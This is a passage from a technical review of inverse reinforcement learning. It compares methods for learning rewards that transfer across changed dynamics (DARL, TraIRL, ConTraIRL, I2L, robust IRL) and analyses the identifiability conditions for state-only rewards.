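### Hiding the next state from the reward

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, reject the assumptions behind the other two views as too strict, because many tasks have rewards that depend on actions and an observer can rarely change the dynamics at will and ask the expert for new demonstrations. Their method, DARL, learns a reward that depends on both states and actions from a single environment.

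DARL targets folded shaping, the potential shaping that an action-dependent reward can absorb from the training dynamics. The shaping term contains Φ(s'), so a network given only s and a must predict the next state to reproduce it. DARL tries to prevent this. One encoder compresses the state, another compresses the action, and a GAIL-style discriminator receives only the two codes, together called z. The encoders are separate because a single encoder given both inputs could predict the next state internally.

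Training then penalizes the mutual information between z and s', which measures how much knowing z helps in predicting s'. Since this is too hard to calculate directly, an extra network q learns to predict s' from z, and the encoders minimise

average of log q(s'|z) over real pairs − average of log q(s'|z) over shuffled pairs.

A shuffled pair combines z with a next state from elsewhere in the data. If q predicts well enough, this difference is an upper bound on the mutual information. The encoders and discriminator together minimise GAIL's classification loss plus η times the difference.

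The weight η must be neither too small nor too large, because the penalty removes information about the current state as well as about the dynamics. A running robot's speed changes little from one step to the next, so a code with no information about the next state would have almost none about the current speed, which the reward needs to measure. On a simulated half-cheetah, Luo and colleagues found that a new policy learned nothing under changed dynamics when η was zero, and that too large an η removed useful information. They used values from 0.0003 on the hopper and walker to 1 on the ant.

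Like AIRL, DARL has to keep its discriminator from forgetting how weaker policies behaved. On the half-cheetah, GAIL discriminators from late in training gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. DARL therefore saves a discriminator every five iterations, 100 in all, and averages their rewards.

Luo and colleagues prove no theorem about transfer, so the evidence for DARL is experimental. They gave it eight expert trajectories, including actions, for each of four simulated robots. They then froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it while gravity varied between episodes, from about half its normral strength to nearly double. Their main measure, reward consistency, is the share of policy updates for which the learned and true rewards agree on whether the policy got better or worse. DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the four robots, and state-only AIRL between 0.29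 and 0.61. Guessing would score about 0.5. The comparison is slightly uneven because they scored each reward on the policies trained with it, not on a common set. But the returns also favor DARL. Policies trained on its reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, while training a policy on the other learned rewards failed.

The results were worse when Luo and colleagues changed the damping in the robots' joints as well as gravity. DARL still did well on three robots, but on the ant it did far worse than a GAIL policy that they had simply copied into the new environment. They suggest that the ant's many state and action variables make it harder for the encoders to remove the dynamics.

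### Rewarding what several environments share

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use demonstrations from two or more environments to find out which features to keep. For example, two ants with different disabled legs move their legs differently, but their torsos travel forward in much the same way. The method, TraIRL, learns a compressed description of the state that makes the experts look similar, and a reward that depends only on that description. It does not need the experts' actions.

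TraIRL trains three components together:

- **An autoencoder.** A single encoder turns states from every environment into abstract states z, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original state. The decoders can supply the details of each body, so z can concentrate on what the bodies have in common.
- **A discriminator.** It estimates the 1-Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's abstract states. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its training also shapes the encoder, so that z keeps the features that distinguish expert behaviour.
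- **A reward R(z).** TraIRL updates it with the covariance rule from f-IRL, using the discriminator's output, to reduce the sum of these distances over all the source environments.

After training, the encoder and reward stay fixed, and a new policy learns from them in a target environment without demonstrations.

Gui and Doshi give a theorem on when such a reward is transferable. It requires that the experts in the source and target environments have similar distributions of abstract states, and that the learner closely match the expert in each source. The learner's distribution in each source is then close to the target expert's, by the triangle inequality.

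This conclusion concerns only the policy trained in the source environment, not the one the reward will produce in the target. Suppose a robot in the source environment can reach only states A and B. The expert goes to A, which is also the best state in the target. A learned reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 50 for a third state C satisfies both conditions, since no policy can reach C in the source. If the robot can reach C in the target, a policy trained there on this reward will go to C. The theorem therefore places no limit on transfer error. An engineer also cannot check its first condition in advance, because that would require an expert in the target environment.

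The experimental results are stronger. For the half-cheetah, one source had a disabled rear leg, the other had a disabled front leg, and the target had no disability. For the ant, different pairs of legs were disabled in the sources and targets. The best of the three competing methods was I2L, which Gangwani and Peng (2020) introduced in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* to train an imitator rather than to produce a reusable reward. The last row of the table is a deliberately difficult case where leg 0 was disabled in both sources and was the only working leg in the target.

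| Target environment | TraIRL | I2L | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, both legs working | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Ant, only leg 0 working | 152 | 150 | 1,655 |

TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's return in the first three targets and 9% in the fourth. The sources for the fourth target contained no example of an expert using leg 0. When Gui and Doshi supplied one expert trajectory from that target and adapted the encoder to it, the score rose to 1,397.

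TraIRL needed several sources to transfer well. A reward learned only from the half-cheetah with a disabled rear leg scored 533 when the front leg was disabled instead, compared with 5,319 for a reward learned with the front leg disabled. On the undamaged half-cheetah, each single-source reward scored between 3,100 and 3,400, compared with 5,835 when TraIRL used both sources. These results support the argument for observing experts under varied dynamics, even though TraIRL is not designed to identify their reward.

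Gui and Doshi also transferred a reward from the ant to the half-cheetah, a robot with different state variables. With one expert trajectory from the half-cheetah, the new policy scored 5,379. Without one, it scored 4,822, but the engineers then had to specify high forward speed as the goal, which is most of what the reward was supposed to contain.

### Recombining known dynamics and known goals

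In TraIRL's running experiments, the goal stays the same while the dynamics change. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) lets both vary. Its learner has seen the target's dynamics and goal separately, but never together. For example, it might observe one half-cheetah walking backward on its front leg and another walking forward on its back leg, and then have to walk forward on its front leg.

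ConTraIRL uses one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. It also divides each task into 20 stages, or phases. For a state s with dynamics d, goal g and phase ψ, the reward is

Φ_d(s,d) · z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g) · z_g(ψ).

Φ_d(s,d) is the dynamics encoder's description of the state, and z_d(ψ) is the average description of expert states with the same dynamics and phase. The second term does the same for the goal. The reward is therefore highest in states that resemble both those of experts with the same dynamics and those of experts with the same goal. Training pulls together the dynamics descriptions of expert states that share dynamics and phase, even when their goals differ, and treats goal descriptions in the same way. It also pushes the learner's states away from the expert's, while the policy learns to reach states closer to the expert's.

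ConTraIRL takes the dynamics as an input, so its reward is undefined for dynamics that no expert has faced. DARL instead tries to remove the dynamics from the reward.

Gui and colleagues prove that the gap the encoders can detect is between a quarter of and twice the true difference between the expert's and learner's state distributions, summed over the two factors. A policy that closes the gap therefore matches the experts for each factor. For an unseen combination, they prove only that the policy will match the experts' average descriptions if some policy can match both averages and each encoder completely ignores the other factor. The second condition did not hold exactly in their experiments, where a simple classifier could predict the goal from the dynamics description 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Matching averages is also a loose requirement, since each dynamics description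 contains only four numbers and each goal description two.

On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL achieved between 93% and 97% of the expert's return on unseen combinations. Replacing the two encoders with one reduced the ant's score from 93% to 27%. The learner trained in the target environment as well as the sources, and had access to 20% of the states from one expert trajectory there, so these results do not come from re-optimising a frozen reward in a new environment. Gui and colleagues varied the share of expert states on the half-cheetah. The table compares ConTraIRL, as a fraction of the expert's return, with TraIRL, with successor feature matching (SFM), which produces no reusable reward, and with PCIL, an imitation method that also contrasts expert and learner states.

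| Share of a target trajectory | ConTraIRL | PCIL | SFM | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With 20% of a target trajectory, a method with no reusable reward does nearly as well as ConTraIRL, so the target data accounts for much of the performance. Without any target data, ConTraIRL fails, even though it still has the correct labels and full source demonstrations for both the dynamics and the goal. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work. Two encoders make better use of scarce data, and the advantage was larger on a simulated care robot that had to feed a person, bring a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar. On that robot, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts and SFM in 31%.

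ConTraIRL also requires more manual work than the other methods. Engineers have to write rules that assign every state to one of the 20 phases, with different rules for different dynamics, so that a given phase means the same thing for a healthy robot and a damaged one.

### Imitating an expert whose dynamics differ

When demonstrations come from a different body or environment, a learner can also train in its own environment from the start. It then does not need a frozen reward, but it cannot simply copy the expert's actions. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) gives the example of a learner on a grid that can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner cannot reproduce an expert's diagonal steps, but it can still reach the same squares.

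I2L gets around this by having the learner imitate its own best attempts. Gangwani and Peng start from AIRL, which needs the actions behind the behaviour it imitates. They keep a small buffer of the learner's trajectories, whose actions are known, and use it in place of the expert's data. The justification is a lower bound on the average of AIRL's learned function f over the expert's states and actions:

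average of f for the expert ≥ average of f for the buffer − L × W₁(expert, buffer).

W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, and L is the most that f can change per unit of distance between inputs. Moving probability from the expert's distribution to the buffer's therefore changes the average of f by at most L times the distance moved. This lets the learner fit f to the buffer, if it also brings the buffer's distribution closer to the expert's.

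The training loop has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the learner's environment and record its trajectories.
2. Train a critic to distinguish the expert's states from the buffer's, and score each trajectory by how expert-like its states are on average.
3. If a new trajectory scores higher than the worst of the five in the buffer, replace that one.
4. Train AIRL with the buffer as the expert, and use the resulting reward to improve the policy.

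The learner produced every trajectory in the buffer, so each one is possible under the learner's dynamics. On the grid, the buffer would gradually fill with staircase routes that pass close to the expert's diagonal. However, the distance in the bound covers states and actions, while the algorithm's critic compares only states because the expert's actions are unknown.

Gangwani and Peng gave the learner one demonstration of 1,000 states and changed one physical property at a time. They halved gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled the friction in its joints. They compared I2L with GAIfO, a variant of GAIL that scores pairs of successive states. Each cell shows the return for I2L, then for GAIfO.

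| Learner's environment | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as expert's | 5,240 / 5,082 | 4,107 / 3,122 | 2,751 / 2,121 | 3,320 / 3,452 |
| Low gravity | 4,155 / 1,518 | 3,547 / 2,995 | 2,566 / 1,683 | 1,617 / 594 |
| High density | 3,975 / −234 | 1,988 / 378 | 1,999 / 440 | 3,319 / 3,667 |
| High friction | 5,554 / 2,883 | 3,825 / 3,858 | 2,084 / 876 | 1,145 / 380 |

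I2L scored highest in 10 of the 12 changed settings, often by a wide margin. Its score still fell by half or more for the walker with high density and for the ant with either low gravity or high friction. Versions of GAIL and AIRL that received the expert's actions generally did worse than I2L, which supports Gangwani and Peng's argument that an expert's actions are of little use once they have different effects.

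I2L mainly produces a policy. Its function f, like that of action-dependent AIRL, depends on the dynamics of the environment in which the learner trained. This probably explains part of its deficit in Gui and Doshi's tests, where new policies trained on I2L's frozen reward reached 70% to 77% of the expert's return in the three easier targets.

### Planning for an opponent

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most theory of any work in this group. Its learner is given how often the expert visits each state, but not the expert's actions or dynamics. The paper assumes that the reward depends only on the state. It starts from a standard algorithm, maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert does.

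Because the reward depends only on the state, a learner that matches these frequencies earns the same return as the expert. This is a problem if the expert worked under worse conditions, because the learner will reproduce the effects of the expert's bad luck. Suppose an expert chooses between a door to a good room, worth 1 per step, and a door to a bad room, worth −1 per step, and then stays in the room it enters. It always chooses the good door, but a faulty mechanism sends it to the bad room 10% of the time. The learner's mechanism works perfectly, so to match the expert's frequencies it must deliberately choose the bad door 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 7.2, while always choosing the good door would earn 9.

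Viano and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss, relative to the policy the same algorithm would learn from an expert with the learner's own dynamics:

loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ)² × d.

R is the largest absolute reward, and d is the sum over next states of the absolute differences between the two transition laws, at the state and action where that sum is largest. In the example, d is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. Returns in the example lie between −9 and 9, so the loss could not exceed 18 even without the bound. Viano and colleagues describe the bound as tight. The loss in their example, which is also the example used here, does grow in proportion to d, but it is only 1 − γ times the bound.

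The opposite problem arises when the learner's conditions are worse than the expert's. An expert with a working mechanism always reaches the good room, and no learner with a faulty one can match that. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether any policy can match the expert, based on the rank of a system of linear equations. But the equations allow negative probabilities, so a problem can pass the test even when no valid policy matches the expert.

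Their solution is to train the learner against an opponent. At each step, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability α, and an opponent chooses it with probability 1 − α, trying to make the return as low as possible. The next state therefore follows

αT(s'|s,a) + (1 − α)T(s'|s,b),

where a is the learner's action, b is the opponent's and T is the learner's own transition law. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the two players together visit states as often as the expert did. It then discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. Training against an opponent in this way stands in for preparing for the worst transition law within a distance of 2(1 − α) from the learner's own.

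In the two-door example with α = 0.9, the opponent acts on 10% of turns and picks the bad door each time. These turns account for all of the expert's visits to the bad room, so the learner's own policy can always pick the good door and lose nothing. Viano and colleagues prove that the loss disappears in this example when α = 1 − d/2.

Their general bound for the robust method is worse than the one for the standard method because it adds the term 2(1 − α)R/(1 − γ)² for the opponent. The robust method's advantage is therefore proven only in special cases, and the evidence for the general case is experimental. Viano and colleagues tested both methods in five grid environments where random jumps disturbed the expert, the learner or both. As the expert's environment became noisier, the standard method's returns fell, while the robust method stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward.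 When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method did slightly worse than the standard one because it was trained to handle disturbances that the expert had not faced.

These results use the best of four values of α for each environment. In practice, an engineer would have to choose α from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. An opponent that is too weak leaves some of the original loss, while one that is too strong makes the policy overcautious.

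Dynamics-adapted imitation learning, a method from 2023, estimates the mismatch between the expert's dynamics and the learner's instead of planning for the worst case. It trains two classifiers to tell these dynamics apart and uses their output to correct the reward in adversarial imitation.

### Untested changes and unchecked conditions

Success under the changes that experimenters have tried doesn't guarantee success under others. This objection is serious here because the tests are so similar. Most involve simulated running robots with altered physical constants or disabled joints, and much of the true reward in these tasks is for forward speed, so a method that detected only forward speed would pass many of them. When Gui and Doshi perturbed each of the ant's state variables in turn, TraIRL's abstract state responded most to the forward speed of the torso.

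The results were weaker when the goal was harder to find. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a robot feeding a person and used it to train the robot to scratch an itch. The new policy scored −20.1, about the same as I2L's −19.6 and far below the expert's −1.2. Its score rose to −3.8 only after they added a hand-written bonus for reaching the goal.

An engineer may also be unable to tell whether a reward will transfer. TraIRL has a setting that controls how smooth the discriminator must be. Changing it from 10 to 1 slightly raised the half-cheetah's scores in both source environments, from about 4,400 to 4,600, but cut its score in the target from 5,835 to 3,228. An engineer comparing only the source scores would have chosen 1, the worse setting for the target.

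Defenders of these methods can reply that the identification theorems rarely guarantee anything in practice either. Fu and colleagues believed that their environments were decomposable but did not report checking. The rank tests of Rolland and colleagues require a full table of transition probabilities, which nobody has for a physical robot. A theorem's assumptions can also fail. Running tasks usually penalize large actions, which puts them outside the theorem behind state-only AIRL, and in Luo and colleagues' comparison, AIRL's reward was a poor guide on all four robots.

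This reply weakens the case for relying on the theorems, but it doesn't make the untested changes safer. When a theorem's assumption fails, an engineer at least has something specific to investigate, such as whether effort matters to the expert or whether two experts want the same thing. For DARL or TraIRL, the closest equivalent is training policies in simulation under many more kinds of change before using the learned reward. To score those policies, the engineer needs either the true reward or a person who can judge the behaviour.

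## When is a state-only reward the right one?

Learning r(s) from a single environment is safe if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an additive constant and the expert's true reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues' theorem is meant to guarantee the first condition whenever all states are linked, but their proof is sound only when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the guarantee can fail completely.

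### Linked states are not enough

Consider an environment with three states and two actions. From every state, action x leads to state 2, while action y leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. An agent can reach all three states in one step from wherever it is, so every state is linked to every other and the environment is decomposable. The expert likes state 3, but a learner infers that it likes state 1:

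| State | True reward r | Learned reward r' | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy if some function b of state satisfies

r'(s) − r(s) = γ × (average of b over next states) − b(s)

for both actions. The last column of the table is such a function. After x the agent is in state 2, where b is 0. After y the average of b is (−1 + 1)/2, which is also 0. The right-hand side is therefore −b(s) whichever action the agent takes, and −b is exactly the difference between the two rewards. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, both rewards make the agent choose y 61% of the time in every state. It takes y because y gives it an even chance of reaching the state it likes, and an observer cannot tell which state that is.

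The proof by Fu and colleagues has a gap in this case, where b has a different value in each of the three states but the same average after either action.

In a new environment where agents can choose their next state, an agent trained on the true reward goes to state 3 and stays there, while one trained on the learned reward goes to state 1 and stays there. Starting from state 2 with γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the first earns 9 and the second earns nothing.

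AIRL itself would learn neither of these rewards. Its discriminator takes the actual next state as input, and once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 on every transition. The function f must therefore have the same value whether y leads to state 1 or state 3, which forces the shaping function h to be equal in those two states. Solving for the rest gives g = (0.5, 0, 0.5), up to a constant. The true reward, combined with the true value function, would make the discriminator output 0.61 when y leads to state 3 and 0.39 when it leads to state 1, so the discriminator would classify the data worse with the true reward than with g. In the new environment, an agent trained on g has no reason to prefer state 3 to state 1.

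### The correct condition

The equation for b must hold for every action. Subtracting one action's version from another's removes everything except the dynamics:

Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a')] b(s') = 0, summing over next states.

A constant b always solves this, because the probabilities for each action add up to 1. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if there are no other solutions (Corollary 3). They also showed that any b that varies between states changes the reward by more than a constant.

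Rolland and colleagues write the same condition as a rank. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the transition matrices of the actions, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Stack the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on on top of each other. The condition is

rank = |S| − 1.

The three-state example has only one difference, and all three of its rows are (−1/2, 1, −1/2), so the rank is 1, but identification requires a rank of 2.

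Like the rank test for two environments, this test needs no demonstrations. It also shows that the example can be repaired by adding a third action z, which does the same as x except that in state 2 it leads to state 1. The new difference T₁ − T₃ contains the row (−1, 1, 0), which raises the rank to 2. The expert's use of z in state 2 is then enough to reveal whether it likes state 1.

Linking is still necessary, because a reward is never identifiable when some states are unlinked, as on the chessboard. Cao and colleagues proved that linking is also sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if the actions in every state have as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. The three-state example fails the second condition because it has three possible next states but only two actions. A simpler failure, which they also mention, is an environment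 with a single action. Random transitions may link all its states, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

The condition fails when some varying feature of the state has an expected next value that the agent cannot influence. A realistic example is a gambler who plays only fair games, so that their expected wealth after a bet equals their wealth before it, whatever the stake. An observer can learn from the stakes whether the gambler enjoys risk, but not whether they would rather be rich or poor, because a fixed bonus or penalty per unit of wealth adds the same expected amount to every betting strategy. That preference affects the gambler's choices only when someone offers them a bet with favourable odds.

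Exogenous variables, such as the weather, cause a stronger version of the same problem. A 100-square grid with four kinds of weather has 400 states, so identification needs a rank of 399. But any function of the weather alone solves the equation for b, and these functions form a four-dimensional space, so the rank is at most 396.

### How often do environments meet the condition?

If someone draws each action's transition probabilities independently at random from a continuous distribution, the rank is |S| − 1 with probability 1, because a lower rank would require exact numerical coincidences. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random 16-state problems of this kind, so the true reward was identifiable there even though the transitions were random. But such coincidences arise from structure, which designed and natural environments have.

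Two papers from 2024 claim that environments suitable for AIRL are common. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to answer critics who had called decomposability too idealised. They average the equation for b over the expert's actions, which gives a single matrix P of the probabilities with which the expert moves between states. They then propose that AIRL can recover a transferable reward if

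rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix. They call this condition "very feasible" in practice, on the informal grounds that real data are too complex and noisy to contain exact linear relationships.

This condition differs from that of Cao and colleagues, and it does not establish identifiability. An observer learns about the reward by comparing actions, and averaging over the actions discards the comparison. The rank of P − I measures whether the expert's movements can get trapped in more than one separate part of the environment. They cannot in the three-state example, where each row of P is about (0.31, 0.39, 0.31) and P − I has rank 2. The example therefore passes the proposed test even though its reward is not identifiable. An environment with a single action can also pass.

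The test can also fail when the reward is identifiable. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which states 1 and 3 are impossible to leave, and state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. Here P − I has rank 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But that depends on which actions are available, and different sets of actions can give the same P. If state 2 has three actions, each leading to a different state, the stacked differences have rank 2 and the reward is identifiable. If it has one action with a random outcome, the observer learns nothing about the reward.

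The derivation in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also treats the difference between the two rewards as zero when solving for b, although that difference is the unknown. The rank condition cannot hold for γP − I at any γ below 1, so the argument relies on γ approaching 1. Zhang withdrew the paper on 27 October 2024.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), which shares two authors with the previous paper, has the same rank condition but replaces the informal argument with a theorem from random matrix theory, the study of the typical properties of very large matrices with random entries. The theorem assumes that the engineer does not know P and represents this ignorance with a flat Dirichlet prior, under which every possible distribution over next states is equally likely. As the number of states grows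 without limit, with high probability P − I has one singular value of zero, and all the others differ from 1 by at most about |S| to the power −1/4, which is 0.14 for 2,500 states. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it is |S| − 1. Simulations in the paper with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

The prior describes most physical environments poorly. It spreads each move over nearly every state, whereas a robot on a grid can reach only a few neighbouring squares. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to obstacles that rule out some transitions, but only if the obstacles affect few states. In their simulated maze, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

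More basically, the theorem is about the wrong matrix. The singular values near 1 come from subtracting the identity matrix, which does not appear in the difference between two actions' transition matrices. By the bounds in the theorem's proof, the difference between two random transition matrices with 2,500 states has singular values that are all below about 0.08. This difference still has rank |S| − 1, so the reward is identifiable in principle, but each action scatters the agent so widely that the actions hardly differ. If the states' values have a standard deviation of 1, the expected next values of two actions typically differ by less than 0.03, and a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 chooses between them almost evenly. The observer would therefore need very precise estimates of the expert's policy to recover the reward, even under the prior that was supposed to show that AIRL's requirements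 are easily met.

### When the expert cares about its actions

The other premise often fails because rewards can depend on actions as well as states. Robots spend energy, drivers dislike braking hard, and the firm in Rolland and colleagues' example pays for its investments. Effort has been part of the inverse problem from the start. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal behaviour. Cao and colleagues analyse a problem of this type whose reward includes a squared-action term.

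Leaving out a small effort cost would do little harm if the learner got everything else right. Suppose the true reward is u(s) minus a nonnegative effort cost, and the learner recovers u exactly. Under any dynamics, a policy trained on u does at least as well on u as the policy that is optimal for the true reward, so it can do worse on the true reward only by incurring more effort cost. The transfer error therefore cannot exceed the total effort cost of the trained policy.

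However, a learner restricted to r(s) may not recover u, because it can explain the expert's reluctance to make an effort only by changing the values of states. Suppose an agent can pull a stiff lever, which has an effort penalty of 0.6 and opens a door to room G, or a light lever, which has no penalty and opens a door to room H. G is worth 1, H is worth 0.5, and the episode ends when the agent enters either room. With γ = 0.9, pulling the stiff lever is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.3 and pulling the light one is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the expert favours the light lever. A state-only learner attributes the whole difference of 0.15 to the rooms and concludes that H is worth 0.15 / 0.9 ≈ 0.17 more than G.

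If an electrician then swaps the wiring, the light lever opens the door to G and is worth 0.9, while the stiff one is worth 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15. The agent still goes to H under the learned reward, so it pulls the stiff lever and gets 1.05 less than it would have from the light lever, which a learner that had recovered u would have pulled.

An observer can sometimes detect that the premise is false. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues states that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v of state satisfies

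λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s)] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a')] v(s')

for every state and pair of actions. In words, the expert's preference between two actions must match the difference in where they lead. On a 100-square grid with four moves there are 300 independent comparisons and 100 unknown values. One of the unknowns is just a constant, so at least 201 constraints remain that an expert with action costs would probably violate. If nothing fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest using the v with the smallest squared error, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible in that sense.

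Passing the test proves little when there are few actions. The two-lever example passes because the expert makes only one meaningful choice, which can always be explained by adjusting the values of G and H. If the agent also had to pull a lever to leave G or H, and either lever worked, the expert would avoid the stiff one there too. The example would then fail the test, because no state-only reward can explain a preference between two actions with the same effect. The test also requires the expert's action probabilities, which can't always be recovered from state-only demonstrations.

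### The half-cheetah result

Restricting the reward to the state lowered AIRL's return most on the half-cheetah, from 1839.8 to 891.9 with no change in the dynamics. The missing penalty for large actions probably does not explain the whole loss, because maximum likelihood and f-IRL came much closer to their experts with state-only rewards on the same kind of robot. AIRL's discriminator also has to fit the expert's action probabilities, and when g depends only on the state, it can do so only through h. If the expert's preference for small torques does not show up in the next state, the fit gets worse everywhere, and the policy trains on that worse fit. This explanation is consistent with the scores, though no experiment has isolated it. The restriction is therefore riskier in AIRL than the size of the action penalty alone would suggest.

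### Adding more to the state

A defender of state-only rewards can reply that the engineer decides what the state includes. If the expert cares about something that r(s) leaves out, the engineer can add it to the state.

A reward for running forwards cannot depend on position alone, but a state-only reward works well if the state also includes velocity. Velocity is easy to carry over to a new body, because a metre per second is the same on two legs as on four, and an observer can estimate it from video.

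Some penalties for effort can be handled in a similar way. Suppose the robot has a battery gauge and the expert loses a reward of 1 for each unit of charge it uses. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1/9 per step for each unit still in the battery has the same effect. Using one unit now forfeits 1/9 at every later step, for a discounted total of (1/9)(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. This reward depends only on the state, so a new robot that uses more energy to walk has different dynamics but the same reward.

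Adding the gauge to the state multiplies the number of states, so a grid of 100 squares with 50 levels of charge has 5,000. The new robot also needs a gauge that measures the same thing in the same units, and the demonstrations must include actions that use different amounts of energy. If every move uses one unit, the expert can't affect how fast the charge falls, and we can't infer from its behaviour how much it values energy.

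If no such gauge exists, the engineer can add the previous action to the state. The reward can then penalize an action one step late. With a discount factor of 0.9, an effort penalty of 0.6 becomes a penalty of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 on the next step. This reward is formally state-only, but it brings back the ambiguity that the restriction to states was supposed to remove.

On a 100-square grid that wraps around at its edges, with four moves, the enlarged state is a square together with the move that led there, which gives 400 states. From each square the agent can reach four of these states, which it can't reach from any other square, so the states fall into 100 groups with no links between them. The rank is 300 instead of the 399 needed, which leaves 100 numbers free, the same as for an unrestricted reward r(s,a) on this grid.

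The engineer can avoid most of this by restricting how the reward depends on the previous action. If the reward is r(s) plus a fixed penalty for each of the four moves, only two numbers remain free on this grid, the usual constant and the size of the chessboard pattern. Adding an action that stays in place removes the chessboard pattern. The restriction assumes that a move has the same penalty wherever the agent makes it, which would be wrong for a robot on a hillside.

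A penalty on actions may not transfer to another robot, even if it was identified correctly. A penalty on torque at the knee, for example, is undefined for a wheeled robot, which has no knee. On a damaged robot, the same command may use a different amount of energy, so the penalty is right only if the expert cared about the command itself rather than the energy it used. Learning the penalty also requires knowing which commands the expert gave, so an engineer who adds past actions to the state can no longer learn from demonstrations that record only states.

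## How different must the environments be, and how much data is needed?

The rank tests give only a yes or a no, and they assume that the observer knows every expert's policy exactly. With a limited set of recordings, an observer can only estimate those policies, and many different rewards may fit the estimates about equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two environments can pass the two-environment rank test even though the exact opposite of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

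### A reward with its sign reversed

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Two experts pursue this reward:

- In environment 1, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In environment 2, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

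In environment 1 the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random and every state-only reward fits. All the evidence about the reward comes from environment 2, where the expert slightly avoids action 0 in state 0. For any β above zero, the matrix has rank 3, which is what the test requires for two states. Knowing the exact policies would therefore be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

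If the sign is reversed, so that state 1 has a reward of −1, the reward still fits environment 1 perfectly. In environment 2 with β = 0.01, the expert takes action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward would take it 49.8% of the time. An observer would need to see about 50,000 visits to state 0 for the standard error of the observed frequency to be as small as the expert's departure from 50%.

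In environment 3, an agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1, which it can never leave. An agent trained on the true reward moves with probability 79% at each step, while one trained on the reversed reward moves with probability 4%. With both starting states equally likely, the reversed reward loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, entropy bonuses included. (The paper's printed formula for environment 3 puts the choice in state 1, but the reported loss of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

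Restricting the reward to a function of state would not have prevented this, because the reversed reward also depends only on state. Environment 2 alone even passes the rank test for state-only rewards.

Finite data always leave some error, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace exact transfer with a tolerance. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, a policy trained on that reward falls short of the best policy by at most ε, measured by the true reward. Fu and colleagues' disentangled reward is the case ε = 0.

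### Angles between environments

An expert's policy in one environment determines r(s,a) only up to folded shaping terms of the form v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s'), where T is the environment's transition law. These terms form an |S|-dimensional subspace of the space of all reward tables. Observing a second expert under a different transition law leaves only the terms that are in both subspaces. Constants are always in both, and the rank test checks whether anything else is.

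Two subspaces can share only the constants and still be nearly parallel, like two lines that cross at a single point but at a very shallow angle. The true reward lies at the crossing, but with finite data, the learner knows only that it is close to both lines. The reward must then be near the crossing if the lines meet at right angles, but it could be much farther away if the angle is very shallow, because points far from the crossing can still be close to both lines.

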